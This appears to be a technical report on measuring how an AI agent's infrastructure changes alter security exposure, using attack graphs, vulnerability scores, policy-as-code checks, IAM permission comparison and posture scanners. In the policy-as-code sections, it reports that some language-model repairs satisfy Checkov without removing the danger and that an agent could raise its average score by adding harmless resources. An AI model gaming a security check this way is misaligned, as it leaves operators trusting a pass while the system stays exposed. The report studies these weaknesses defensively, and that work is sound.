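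However, a Bayesian network can't contain loops, so someone has to remove any from the attack graph first. The number of possible combinations of compromised and uncompromised machines also doubles with each added machine. Programs can avoid listing every combination when each machine depends on only a few others, but they may have to approximate the probabilities in a large, densely connected network.

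### CVSS and the source of the step values

All these results depend on the five numbers in the table. Singhal and Ou derive the values for software flaws from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. They use version 2, which combines six ratings. Three describe how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is and how many times the attacker has to log in. The other three describe the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability.

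Singhal and Ou use only the complexity rating, converting high complexity to a step probability of 0.2, medium to 0.6 and low to 0.9. Leaving out the damage is reasonable, because a flaw can be disastrous and still be hard to exploit. The Apache flaw, for example, has a severity of 7.6 but a step probability of 0.2. However, Singhal and Ou give no data to support the three values, and they acknowledge that CVSS ratings are too coarse.

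Other conversions are just as defensible. CVSS version 2 also gives the Apache flaw an overall exploitability score of 4.9 out of 10. Some researchers divide this score by ten, which gives a step probability of 0.49, more than twice the value in the example.

The mapping is also out of date. In version 3, attack complexity can only be high or low (Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues, 2026, *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*), so nothing corresponds to the 0.6. The same paper describes version 3.1 as the most widely accepted. Version 4.0 is the latest, but *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) notes that it is not yet widely adopted. Applying the method to current scores requires a new mapping.

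A deeper problem is that CVSS was never a measure of likelihood. Its base ratings describe properties of the flaw, and the researchers added the step of turning them into a probability. NIST's *Security Risk Analysis Using Attack Graphs* (2016), a page about the same research, goes too far in stating that CVSS "gives the likelihood that a single attack step is successfully executed".

The two values for employees' behaviour don't come from CVSS at all. Singhal and Ou suggest asking the administrator multiple-choice questions about how likely users are to visit a malicious site. Let m be the answer. The exposure change from the agent's rule is then:

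ΔR = 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 × m = 0.432m

The result is proportional to the administrator's guess. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the database's compromise probability.

| Assumption | Without the rule | With the rule | Exposure change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.12 | 0.47 | +0.35 |
| Employee visits a malicious site with probability 0.2, not 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 | +0.09 |
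| Apache step has probability 0.49, not 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | +0.22 |
| Company has patched the web server | 0 | 0.43 | +0.43 |

The rule increases exposure in every row, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. An engineer would need better evidence for the inputs to claim that this rule is twice as dangerous as another change.

The value of m also doesn't account for the number of workstations, because the model treats them as one machine with one careless user. Suppose there are 20 employees, each with a 5% chance of opening a malicious page, and the browser exploit works on all of their machines or none. Opening the database to one workstation increases exposure by 0.432 × 0.05, or about 0.02. If the agent opens it to all 20, the chance that at least one employee opens the page is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, and exposure increases by about 0.28. If the task required access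 for only one analyst, about 0.26 of that increase was unnecessary.

### EPSS

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a machine-learning model to estimate, for each publicly listed flaw, the probability that someone will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. The model learns from past attacks recorded by security companies' sensors, and EPSS publishes new scores every day.

The current version, EPSS v5, began on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, reports that v5 scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect ranking would score 1.0.

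Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) tested version 4 independently in *Ties at the Top*. They imagined a security team that can examine only 5% of newly published flaws, and reconstructed each flaw's scores as they stood 30 days after publication. They then checked which flaws the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities over the next 180 days. CISA listed 40 of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025. The team would have caught 16 of them by following EPSS and five by following CVSS.

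In the first quarter of 2026, CVSS did slightly better than EPSS, catching four of 11 flaws rather than three. That reversal may be luck, because so many flaws share a CVSS score of 9.8 that the order of the tied flaws determines most of the list. With a different order, CVSS could have caught anywhere from one to five. Tie order can't explain EPSS's lead in 2025, because the best possible order would have raised the CVSS total only to nine. Even so, 21 of the 40 flaws in 2025 were on neither list.

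Many exploited flaws also have low EPSS scores until the attacks become known. Koscinski and colleagues found in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) that fewer than 20% of the flaws on CISA's list had ever scored above 0.5 before CISA listed them, and 22.4% had no earlier score. A low score is therefore weak reassurance about any particular flaw, though this doesn't prove that the scores were wrong. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, attackers should exploit about 100 of them, all with low scores.

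A step probability in an attack graph is the chance that an attacker who has already reached the machine will succeed. An EPSS score estimates the chance that anyone, anywhere, will try to exploit a flaw within a month, so it shouldn't be used directly as a step probability. Suppose the MySQL flaw is easy to exploit but rarely targeted, and has an EPSS score of 0.01. An intruder on a workstation might still have a 90% chance of exploiting it successfully, so the EPSS score would understate the step probability by a factor of 90.

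EPSS scores also change from day to day, which can distort a before-and-after comparison. On the day version 5 began, one flaw's score rose from 0.04% to 0.71%, according to cvelogic's page on the flaw, *CVE-2026-5213*. The new model probably caused the jump. An engineer who calculated the baseline on 14 June and the result of an agent's action on 15 June might have blamed the agent for the increase. Both calculations should use scores from the same day.

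### LEV

EPSS deliberately ignores whether anyone has exploited a flaw before, so it gives scores that are too low for flaws already in use. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a NIST white paper, propose a metric called LEV to fill this gap. It estimates the chance that someone has already tried to exploit the flaw, using the rule for alternative paths with months in place of paths:

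LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the flaw's EPSS scores at 30-day intervals since it first received one. The program scales down the last score if its interval is incomplete. Mell and Spring write "at least" because past exploitation makes further exploitation more likely than EPSS assumes. In one of their examples, a flaw in a plugin for the website software WordPress has a LEV of 0.70, although none of its 20 scores was above 0.16.

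Small errors can accumulate in the same way. Mell and Spring acknowledge that if EPSS overestimates a flaw's probability of exploitation every month for the same reason, the errors aren't independent and the formula compounds them. The metric also misses many flaws, since even a list of every flaw with a LEV above 0.1 would include no more than 60% of those on CISA's list. Mell and Spring used EPSS version 3 in their tests, and they say LEV's margin of error is unknown because the data needed to measure it isn't public.

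LEV has the same limitation as EPSS for attack graphs, since it counts attempts, not successes. It can still help set a step's probability. If attackers have been using a flaw for months, someone has probably built a working exploit, so a value of 0.2 for "high complexity" looks too low.

### The reconstructed Ukrainian power grid

Herttuainen, Hellsten and colleagues (2026), at Aalto University in Finland and the defence company Lockheed Martin, applied these ideas to the December 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid. Hackers cut power to as many as 225,000 customers for about three hours, the first confirmed blackout from a cyberattack. In *AI-Based Vulnerability Assessment Capability and Cyber Attack Graph Analysis*, the researchers built an attack graph of a grid operator's network and calculated how an attack would spread through it.

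For each program, they combine all its known flaws into one step probability:

p = 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₙ)

Each e is one flaw's exploitability score divided by the highest possible score. The formula treats every flaw as an independent chance to get in, so the result quickly approaches 1 as flaws are added. Ten flaws at 0.5 give 1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 0.999. If an agent then installs a component with an eleventh such flaw, the probability rises by only 0.0005. Patching five of the original ten lowers it only to 0.97.

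Saturation matters in practice because real machines have many flaws; one workstation in the study had 170. The assumption that exploit attempts succeed or fail independently is also doubtful, because an attacker who lacks the skill to exploit one flaw in a program is more likely than average to fail at the others. The engineer could instead use the probability of exploiting the easiest flaw, but then another flaw of the same difficulty wouldn't change the result.

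The study's node-removal experiment is more useful for measuring the effect of an action. For each machine in turn, the researchers set the exploitability of every flaw to zero, as if someone had fully secured the machine, and recalculated the expected impact of an attack on its final target. Securing a control-system interface near the attacker's entry point reduced the impact most. Securing the database server made no difference, even though it had the highest expected impact of any single machine, because no path to the chosen target went through it. An engineer could reverse the experiment by adding the flaw or connection that an agent introduced, but the result would depend just as heavily on the chosen target.

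The match with the real attack is weaker evidence than it seems. The operator's network layout was not public, so the researchers had to assume which machines and software it contained and how they were connected. They had no data on how likely an attack was to pass along each connection, so they set that probability to 1. They report that their methods found the same attack routes and exploits as the historical record. But according to the record they summarise, the attackers used phishing emails, access to stored credentials and a badly configured firewall. The researchers' highest-scoring attack instead exploits a flaw in a remote-login program, and that flaw's catalogue number dates from 2016, the year after the blackout.

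That attack also illustrates the problem of shared steps. It uses the same flaw three times on the same machine, first to bypass a protection, then to gain privileges and finally to run commands. The researchers multiply the three probabilities of 0.77 and get 0.46. If one working exploit achieves all three steps, the probability is 0.77.

The results also depend on the scoring system. The researchers ran the analysis with CVSS and with IronMiner, Lockheed Martin's own score for how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. The two agreed on which machines near the entry point mattered most, perhaps partly because machines with dozens of flaws come out close to 1 under either system. They diverged farther into the network, where the average expected impact on one switch was 0.9 with CVSS and 7.3 with IronMiner. Hellsten and colleagues added EPSS and a decision-based system called SSVC, compared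 all four on the same reconstructed network, and found a high degree of disagreement.

### Flaws nobody knows about

None of these scores, including CVSS and EPSS, covers a flaw that nobody has reported yet. Critics can fairly object that any probability given to a step that exploits such a flaw would be invented. Singhal and Ou list unknown flaws among the open problems for their method.

Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs, as in the earlier example of two interacting changes, requires no probability. In 2010, Wang, Jajodia, Singhal and Noel proposed such a measure, k-zero-day safety, where k is the smallest number of different unknown ("zero-day") flaws an attacker would need. It relies only on the assumption that an attacker is less likely to have two suitable unknown flaws than one, and less likely still to have three.

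Because k counts only different flaws, it reveals a danger that multiplying step probabilities would miss. Suppose the company has patched every known flaw in the example network. An outsider needs one unknown flaw for the web server and another for the database, so k is 2. An agent then installs the same remote-support program on both servers and opens its port from the internet to the web server and from there to the database. An attacker could now take over both machines with a single unknown flaw in that program, so k falls to 1. If the chance that an attacker has any given unknown flaw were 5%, treating the two takeovers as independent would give a probability of 0.05², or 0.25%, when the correct figure is 5%, twenty times as high.

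But k is crude because it only takes whole numbers. In the same fully patched network, the agent's original firewall rule now lets an outsider combine a browser flaw with a database flaw, but k stays at 2 because the outsider still needs both. For a dishonest employee at a workstation, k falls from 2 to 1.

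## What a change newly permits: policy-as-code and permission comparison

An attack graph needs an inventory of machines and flaws, and assigning probabilities to it also requires guesses about attackers. Two simpler kinds of tool need only the proposed change. A policy-as-code checker tests whether the new configuration breaks a rule, and a permission comparison tests whether a new access policy allows anything the old one did not. Both can run before anyone builds anything, but they usually give a yes or no instead of an amount.

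### How a change becomes a plan

Many companies manage their servers, networks and permissions by writing files that describe what should exist, a practice called infrastructure as code. Terraform is the most widely used program for building from these files. When an engineer or an agent edits the files, Terraform compares them with its record of what already exists and writes a plan listing the resources it would create, modify or delete. A resource is a single item, such as a server, a storage bucket or a group of firewall rules.

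Terraform can export the plan as JSON, a text format that other programs can read. Each entry gives a resource's type, the action Terraform would take, and the resource's settings before and after that action. Having both states in one file makes it convenient to measure a change in exposure.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose program that tests data against rules its users write. Checkov, another popular checker, comes with ready-made rules and reports a pass or fail for each resource a rule covers.

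The Terraform plan marks some values as unknown, such as a new server's address, because the cloud provider assigns them only when Terraform builds the resource. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial on checking plans, advises rule writers to confirm first that the plan contains the information they need. The plan also omits anything an agent does outside Terraform. The agents in Glow's screenshot case created public repositories directly, so there was no plan to check.

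### One rule and five plans

Suppose a company wants no database port open to the whole internet. MySQL normally listens on port 3306, and the address range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every ordinary (IPv4) internet address. In Rego, OPA's rule language, the rule could look like this:

```
deny contains msg if {
    some r in input.resource_changes
    r.type == "aws_security_group"
    some opening in r.change.after.ingress
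    opening.from_port <= 3306
    opening.to_port >= 3306
    "0.0.0.0/0" in opening.cidr_blocks
    msg := sprintf("%v opens the database port", [r.address])
}
```

A security group is a set of firewall rules in Amazon Web Services (AWS), and "ingress" lists the incoming connections it allows. OPA searches the plan for a security group that, after the change, has an ingress rule whose port range includes 3306 and whose permitted addresses include 0.0.0.0/0. If it finds one, it returns the message and the plan fails.

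Suppose the agent lets the workstations, which have the addresses 10.0.2.0/24, query the database. Its plan then opens port 3306 to that range. The resource type and the ports match the rule, but the addresses don't, so the plan passes. If the agent had written 0.0.0.0/0 instead, every line of the rule would match and the plan would fail.

The plan that passes is the same action that raised the database's compromise probability from 0.12 to 0.47 in Singhal and Ou's model. The rule works as written, because it forbids opening the port to everyone and this plan opens it only to the workstations.

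Other plans show how much a rule violation can differ from a change in exposure. We assume in the table that the database has a public address, so only the firewall keeps outsiders away.

| Change to the database's security group | Result | Effect on exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the workstations on port 3306 | Pass | Adds a path through the workstations |
| Admit 0.0.0.0/0 on port 3306 | Fail | Anyone can connect to the database |
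| Admit 0.0.0.0/0 on all ports | Pass | Anyone can connect to every port |
| Admit 0.0.0.0/1 and 128.0.0.0/1 on port 3306 | Pass | Anyone can connect to the database |
| Add a label to a group that already admits 0.0.0.0/0 on port 3306 | Fail | None |

Opening all ports passes because Terraform represents "all ports" for AWS as protocol −1 with both port numbers set to 0, and 0 is less than 3306. The two ranges in the fourth row each cover half the internet, so neither equals 0.0.0.0/0. A more carefully written rule could catch both cases. The false alarm in the last row occurs because the rule checks only the settings after the change. Comparing them with the settings before the change would fix that. If the database had no route to the internet, admitting 0.0.0.0/0 would break the rule but let no outsider in. That false alarm would be harder to fix using only the plan's firewall settings.

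Many ready-made rules don't concern access. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven language models write AWS configurations and checked them with Checkov. The two most common failures were storage buckets without event notifications (583 failures) and buckets without a copy in another region (534). The lack of a second copy makes a bucket easier to lose in an outage, but it doesn't help an attacker break in.

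The wrong repair may sometimes reduce exposure more than the right one. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repair a server template with an unencrypted disk. The model left the disk alone and turned off the server's public internet address. Checkov correctly reported that the disk was still unencrypted. But disk encryption does little against an attacker who breaks into the running server over the network, while removing the public address blocks the direct route to the server.

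### A weighted score for plans

OPA's tutorial also has a policy that produces a number. It counts the actions in a plan and multiplies them by these weights:

| Resource | Create | Modify | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Auto-scaling group (a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand) | 10 | 1 | 100 |

A plan that creates one auto-scaling group and one server scores 11. OPA approves a plan automatically if it scores below 30 and doesn't change permissions. The tutorial's larger plan creates three auto-scaling groups and a server, so it scores 31 and OPA rejects it.

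The tutorial calls the limit of 30 the "blast radius", and the score roughly indicates how much a plan could disrupt. Deletions get the highest weights because they are the hardest to undo. As a measure of exposure, the score is often backwards. Deleting a server usually leaves attackers with one fewer target, yet it scores ten times as much as creating one. Replacing a server with an identical one scores 11, because Terraform deletes the old server and creates the new one, but exposure stays about the same.

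The agent's firewall rule scores 0 because security groups have no weight. Opening the database to the whole internet would also score 0. The separate test for permission changes matches only a resource type named exactly "aws_iam", but Terraform's real types have longer names, such as "aws_iam_policy". As printed, the policy would approve a plan whose only change was to make someone an administrator.

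The score depends on the type of each action, not its settings. A company could add weights for firewall rules to this teaching example, but a weight of 5 for each modified security group would score admitting one workstation the same as admitting the whole internet.

### Counting failed checks before and after

A more direct way to measure a change in exposure with a checker is to run it on the old and new configurations and let R be the number of failed checks in each. The result depends heavily on how one counts the failures.

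*Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) studied this with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large. The models wrote Terraform code for 458 tasks, then received error messages from Terraform and Checkov for up to five rounds of repair. The researchers looked for security regressions, meaning checks that passed before a round and failed after it.

Regressions can be counted in more than one way because one check can apply to several resources. A check for encryption, for example, may pass for one storage bucket and fail for another. Under an inclusive count, a check regresses if it passed for at least one resource before the round and failed for at least one after it. By that count, 13.8% of 5,968 repair histories contained a regression. The rate falls to 3.3% under a strict count, which requires the check to pass for every resource it covers before the round and fail for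 every one after it.

Both counts can be wrong. If one bucket is encrypted, another isn't, and the model changes neither, the inclusive count still shows a regression. If two buckets are encrypted and the model removes encryption from one, the strict count shows none. Counting failed pairs of one check and one resource correctly gives 1 − 1 = 0 for the unchanged buckets and 1 − 0 = +1 for the lost encryption. However, this requires matching each resource with its earlier version, which is difficult when a model reorganizes the file. Agyekum and Santos attribute 79% of the repair rounds with inclusive regressions to that kind of restructuring.

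Dividing the failures by the number of resources also tends to favor larger files. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran Checkov and two similar tools, Trivy and KICS, on 634 human-written templates. Files with a single resource averaged 4.5 findings per resource, while files with twenty or more averaged 1.1. An agent could therefore improve its average by adding harmless resources, without repairing anything.

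A plain count also gives a missing backup copy the same weight as an open database. Severity ratings could correct this, but Shaw notes that Checkov provides them only to paying customers, and ratings differ between the tools that do provide them. In *A Comparison of Kubernetes Compliance Standards and Configuration Scanners*, Krieger, Gierlinger and colleagues (2026) converted several tools' ratings to a ten-point scale. Kubesec's rating came to 0.1 and kube-score's to 9.5 for a setting that stops a program from altering its own file system. A change in exposure weighted by severity could therefore vary almost a hundredfold with the choice of tool.

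### Permission comparison as set inclusion

Permissions allow a more exact comparison. An AWS access policy is a list of statements that allow or deny certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. AWS's Identity and Access Management (IAM) Access Analyzer has a check called CheckNoNewAccess, which compares a new policy with an existing one and returns PASS if the new policy allows nothing that the existing one did not. Huawei Cloud's *Checking Whether a Policy Has New Access* describes a similar function.

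Think of a request as a combination of a user, an action, a resource and any relevant circumstances, such as the resource's labels. Let A(P) be the set of all requests that policy P allows. The check returns PASS when:

A(new) ⊆ A(old)

This means every request in the new set is also in the old one. A single request that only the new policy allows causes a FAIL.

AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives a small example. The old policy lets users start and stop only servers whose "Owner" label matches their username. The new policy allows the same two actions without that condition. Suppose the policy applies to Ana, who owns one server, while Ben owns two.

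| Request | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ana starts or stops her own server | Allowed | Allowed |
| Ana starts or stops one of Ben's servers | Refused | Allowed |

The new policy fails the check because Ana can now stop Ben's servers. Swapping the two policies would make the check pass, because the looser policy allows everything the stricter one does.

The new policy is shorter than the old one but allows more. Comparing the text is therefore a poor substitute for comparing permissions. Deleting a condition or a "deny" statement shortens a policy but widens access, while adding a condition to an "allow" statement lengthens the policy and can only narrow what the statement permits.

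The check can't try every request, because there are too many possible resources and circumstances. It uses automated reasoning instead. AWS's *Checks for validating policies* explains that a tool called Zelkova translates policies into logical formulas and gives them to solvers, which are programs that determine whether any combination of values makes a formula true. In simplified form, the question for Ana's policies is whether this can be true:

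(the action is start or stop) and not (the action is start or stop, and the owner is the user)

The formula simplifies to "the action is start or stop, and the owner is not the user". Ben's servers satisfy that, so the answer is FAIL. If the new policy had kept the condition, the formula would require the owner both to be the user and not to be the user. No server could satisfy it, so the solver would have proved that the new policy adds nothing. That proof would also cover servers the company hasn't created yet.

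### Why the comparison gives no magnitude

The solver only has to determine whether at least one new request exists. A policy that lets Ana view one more picture therefore gets the same FAIL as one that gives her control of the whole account. The response includes a short message and identifies a statement that caused the failure, but it doesn't indicate how serious the failure is.

In the example, an engineer could count four new requests, two actions on each of Ben's two servers. The count would rise to six if Ben got a third server, even if nobody changed the policy. A permission to read any file in a bucket covers every possible file name, so the number of requests it allows means little. Requests also differ in importance. Permission to delete one database can matter more than permission to read a thousand public files.

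A FAIL doesn't show that permissions have grown overall. Suppose an agent removes Ana's permission to delete the customer database and lets her read the canteen menu. The check fails because reading the menu is new. The reverse comparison fails too, because only the old policy allowed the deletion. Neither policy's set of permissions contains the other's, so set inclusion can't rank the two policies, although almost any security engineer would prefer the new one.

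Running several checks can recover some information about severity. One AWS check tests whether a policy grants particular actions or access to particular resources, and another, described in AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer Update*, tests for public access. An engineer could then use their own judgment to rank changes by severity, with those that grant only ordinary new access lowest, those that expose a critical resource to a few employees higher, and those that make it public highest.

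The engineer can also choose which policy to compare the new one with. The previous policy serves as a baseline for the state just before the action. AWS also suggests a reference policy that sets a ceiling, such as everything except a few sensitive permissions, but a new policy can add many permissions and still pass. For an agent's work, a better reference would be the narrowest policy that lets the agent finish the task. A PASS would then mean that the agent had granted nothing beyond what the task required.

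### What the submitted policies leave out

According to AWS's documentation, the check uses only the policies submitted to it. It has no information about whether an account belongs to a particular organization, for example, so it can't compare conditions that depend on this. When the solver can't decide a case, which AWS describes as rare, the check returns FAIL. A PASS is therefore strong evidence that the new policy adds no access, while a FAIL means that the policy "might allow new access", in AWS's wording.

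The check ignores other policies and rules, so it can raise false alarms. If another policy already let Ana stop Ben's servers, removing the condition would give her no new power, but the check would still fail. It would also fail if a company-wide rule blocked her from using the new permission.

More worryingly, exposure can rise while the check passes. An agent could apply an unchanged policy to fifty more employees, or copy confidential files into a bucket that the policy already lets many people read. The old and new policies would be identical in both cases. The attack through Qubole's account likewise needed no change to the customers' roles.

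The check also doesn't identify the further access that a new permission can lead to. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. AWS gives the example of a developer who can pass a privileged role to a server. If the developer can also run programs on that server, those programs can use everything the role allows. CheckNoNewAccess would detect the new permission to pass the role, but not the access gained through the server. An attack graph with rules for cloud permissions could include that access.

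### How many faults the checkers find

A permission comparison can prove that a policy adds no access, but a rule checker finds only the faults that someone has written rules for. Krieger and colleagues tested ten checkers on files for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. They planted single faults in secure files, producing 241 files that together broke 79 recommendations. A checker got credit for a recommendation if it caught at least one version of the fault. The table shows the three best checkers, the worst, and Checkov.

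| Checker | All faults (79) | Access-permission faults (26) | Network-policy faults (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| KICS | 43 (54%) | 12 | 0 |
| Trivy | 42 (53%) | 10 | 0 |
| Polaris | 41 (52%) | 7 | 2 |
| Checkov | 30 (38%) | 5 | 0 |
| Kubesec | 19 (24%) | 2 | 0 |

The checkers did worst on access and network faults, which matter most for measuring what a change permits. Of the 31 such faults, KICS found 12 and Checkov found 5. If an agent introduced one of the 26 that Checkov missed, the number of failed checks Checkov reports would be the same before and after the change.

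These rates apply to the tools' default rules, and a company can add its own. The faults came mostly from published security guidelines, so the test doesn't show what share of the faults in real systems the tools would miss. Detection rates depend heavily on which faults are tested. *GenKubeSec* (2024), which also used Kubernetes files, reported that Checkov found 85% of faults and another checker, Terrascan, found 59%, compared with 38% and 32% in Krieger and colleagues' test.

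### Whether checkers' feedback improves models' code

Shaw gave 100 tasks to 12 language model configurations and compared the resulting 1,196 files with the 634 human templates. In files of similar size, the models' code had between 3.2 and 3.9 times as many findings per resource. Just over half the tasks asked for something insecure, such as an open port for remote logins. Without those tasks, the ratio was still between 2.4 and 4.2, depending on the configuration and on who classified the tasks. The human templates came from three public repositories, so they may not represent what companies' own engineers write.

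Feedback from checkers helps, but how much depends on the test. Vargas and colleagues gave models the raw results from Checkov and Trivy and let them revise their code once. The share of Claude Opus 4's files that passed every Checkov rule in the test rose from 8.5% to 20.8%. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, that share rose only from 0.5% to 2.8%, but its pass rate on Trivy, which counted only findings of medium severity or higher, rose from 17.7% to 61.4%. These figures are approximate because the second round left out files that had already passed both checkers and files that no longer worked after revision.

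In Agyekum and Santos's study, the average share of checks passed rose from 73.2% to 83.4% after four rounds of feedback, then fell to 82.6% after the fifth. The set of files changed here too, because a file left the process once it passed every check. The models reversed 37% of the regressions in the inclusive count, usually in the next round.

Chauhan found larger gains on a narrower task. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick each tried to repair 50 faulty Terraform files. A repair counted as successful if it removed the target fault and no new Checkov rule failed. With one attempt, they repaired 32–50% of the files, depending on the model and instructions. With feedback and up to two more attempts, they repaired 68–92%. Opus repaired 17 files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third.

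The improvement was greatest for faults that exposed something to the public, where successes rose from 3 of 18 attempts to 17 of 18. Part of that gain may come from better instructions, because the single-attempt prompt in this comparison told the models only to fix the security problem but didn't say what it was. Newer models have since replaced most of those in these studies and may need less help.

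Passing the targeted check is also a modest standard. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) found that 80 of 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the target finding, but only 10 left a file that passed every Checkov rule. That gap is less serious than it looks, because the prompt told the model to leave unrelated resources alone. The paper also reports that 10 of 14 repairs to real-world files satisfied Checkov without removing the danger. This figure is doubtful, because nine of those ten involve a check that Alsaid and colleagues describe as a test for overly broad permissions, but Vargas and colleagues list as a test for network logging. The concern is still reasonable, since replacing 0.0.0.0/0 with two ranges that each cover half the internet would satisfy the database rule above and leave the port just as open.

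Chauhan's test has a related weakness. The faulty files came from Checkov's own test suite, and Checkov both supplied the feedback and evaluated the repairs. If a repair opened a path that no Checkov rule covers, the model would get no warning and the repair would still count as a success.

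## How a running system scores: security-posture scanners

A posture scanner inspects the running system, so it can find changes an agent made by hand, which policy-as-code checkers miss because they examine only the changes submitted to them. Most posture scanners turn their findings into a score. The simplest way to measure an action's effect would be to subtract the score before it from the score after it, but this is unreliable because scores often don't follow exposure, and differences of the same size often don't mean the same change in exposure.

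### From settings to a score

A posture scanner reads settings such as which services are running, which ports accept connections and which accounts have administrator rights. It compares them with a benchmark, a list of recommended settings. Well-known benchmarks include the CIS Benchmarks, from the Center for Internet Security, and the STIGs, which the US Department of Defense uses. The scanner checks the system against each recommendation and reports each failed check as a finding.

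By default, the open-source scanner OpenSCAP scores a machine by averaging its check results, with more weight given to more severe rules (Preisler, *OpenSCAP Evaluation Report summary*, 2017). It can also weight every rule equally, so a machine that passes 80 of 100 checks scores 80%.

A scanner's score can change even if the system's security doesn't. One OpenSCAP user asked why a machine with 192 passes and no failures had scored only 96.79%. Lukasik replied in *bug in html report* that two checks had returned "unknown", which the default scoring method counts as non-compliant. An agent that removed the scanner's permission to read a setting could therefore lower the score without changing the setting.

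Upgrades cause a similar problem. The security company ERNW, which promotes a competing tool, reports in *Unified Security Hardening with Cross-Platform Native Binaries* (2026) that OpenSCAP's checklist must match the operating system version exactly. Scanning Ubuntu Linux 24.04 with the checklist for 22.04 returns "not applicable" for every rule. After an agent upgrades a machine, there may be no valid score to compare with the old one.

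### Scoring a single machine or service

Lynis, a scanner for Linux and similar systems, produces a "hardening index" from 0 to 100. In a sample report from Akamai, it ran 233 tests and gave the machine 61. In *Lynis hardening index*, Boelen describes the number as just an indicator of the protective measures someone has taken, so a score of 61 doesn't mean the machine is 61% safe.

A more detailed example comes with systemd, the program that starts and manages background services on many Linux systems. Its command "systemd-analyze security" examines the restrictions on a service and gives each setting a value according to its importance. From these it calculates an overall "exposure level" between 0 and 10, where 10 is the most exposed. The systemd manual shows part of the result for the service that manages user logins:

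| What the command found | Value |
|---|---|
| The service can use the machine's network | 0.5 |
| The service runs as root, the account with full control of the machine | 0.4 |
| No list restricts which devices the service can use | 0.2 |

With the settings that the manual leaves out of the example, the overall level is 4.1, which the command labels "OK".

Despite its name, this level often measures blast radius more than exposure. Taking away a service's root privileges limits what attackers can do once they control the service, but doesn't make it harder to reach. The command also examines only the restrictions that systemd applies. If an agent changes a separate firewall so that workstations can connect to a database, the database service's level stays the same.

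The level can be misleading even as a measure of restrictions. A service that can attach and detach parts of the file system can undo many of its other restrictions, and the command accounts for only some of these interactions. An agent that grants a service this permission might therefore cancel several protections while raising the level only a little.

The level also depends on the version of systemd. Ströder (2022), in *SystemCallFilter= and systemd-analyze security*, reported that the same service scored 1.5 on some machines and 3.0 on others. He found that newer versions of the command were ignoring one of the service's restrictions. So an agent that only updated systemd might appear to have doubled the service's exposure.

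### Comparing two snapshots

Microsoft's *Attack Surface Analyzer* is a free tool designed to find what a change did to a machine. An attack surface is the set of ways an attacker could get into a system and possibly damage it. Microsoft built the tool mainly to check software installations, because installers usually run with administrator rights and can change more than anyone intended. An agent with administrator rights can also make unintended changes.

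An administrator scans the machine, runs the installer or agent, and scans again. The scanner then lists the differences in files, user accounts, services, network ports, certificates, firewall settings and several other areas. For example, if an agent installs a remote-support program on a database server, the list might include a new service, a new open port and a new user account, even if the agent reports only the program.

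However, the tool only compares a machine with its own earlier state. If the agent changes a firewall between the workstations and the database server, a scan of the database server will probably show no difference. As with any before-and-after comparison, the list also doesn't separate the agent's changes from those made by others.

A port that the agent opens and closes between the two scans won't appear either. The tool can monitor changes as they happen, but only changes to files and to the Windows registry, a database of settings.

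In *Welcome to the Attack Surface Analyzer wiki!*, Microsoft also warns against scanning live production servers, because the scan can severely slow them. To check an agent's action on such a server, an engineer would have to repeat it on a copy and scan that instead. The scan would show what changed on the machine, but the copy might not have the same connections to the rest of the network.

### Putting a number on the attack surface

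A list of differences has no size. Manadhata, Tan and colleagues (2007), in *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface*, proposed a way to give it one. They divide a program's attack surface into three parts:

- methods, the pieces of the program's code that receive data from outside or send data out;
- channels, such as open network ports, through which an attacker can connect; and
- data items, such as files, through which an attacker can pass something to the program indirectly.

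Each item contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to gain access to it:

contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs to use it. In one comparison, Manadhata and colleagues give root privileges a value of 5 and set effort at 1 if anyone can use the method and at 3 if the attacker needs to log in. A method that runs as root therefore contributes 5 ÷ 1 = 5 if it is open to everyone, and 5 ÷ 3, or about 1.7, if it requires a login.

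Contributions are added up separately for methods, channels and data items. Two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus, show how an additional open service raises the channel total. Courier has two network ports that anyone can connect to, each contributing 1 ÷ 1 = 1. It also has a connection open only to people with an account on the machine, which contributes 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. The total is 2.25. Cyrus has the same kinds of connection and one more open port, where users edit their mail filters, so its total is 3.25.

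An agent that starts a service on a new port open to everyone would add 1 to the channel total. If only people with an account on the machine could connect, it would add 0.25. The service's code and files would also increase the other two totals.

This measure covers the program but not the network around it. In the earlier example, MySQL was already listening on its port before the agent let the workstations connect, so the database's attack surface doesn't change, although an attack graph would show a new path. A new service adds 1 to the channel total even if a firewall blocks every outside connection to it, in which case an attack graph would show no new path.

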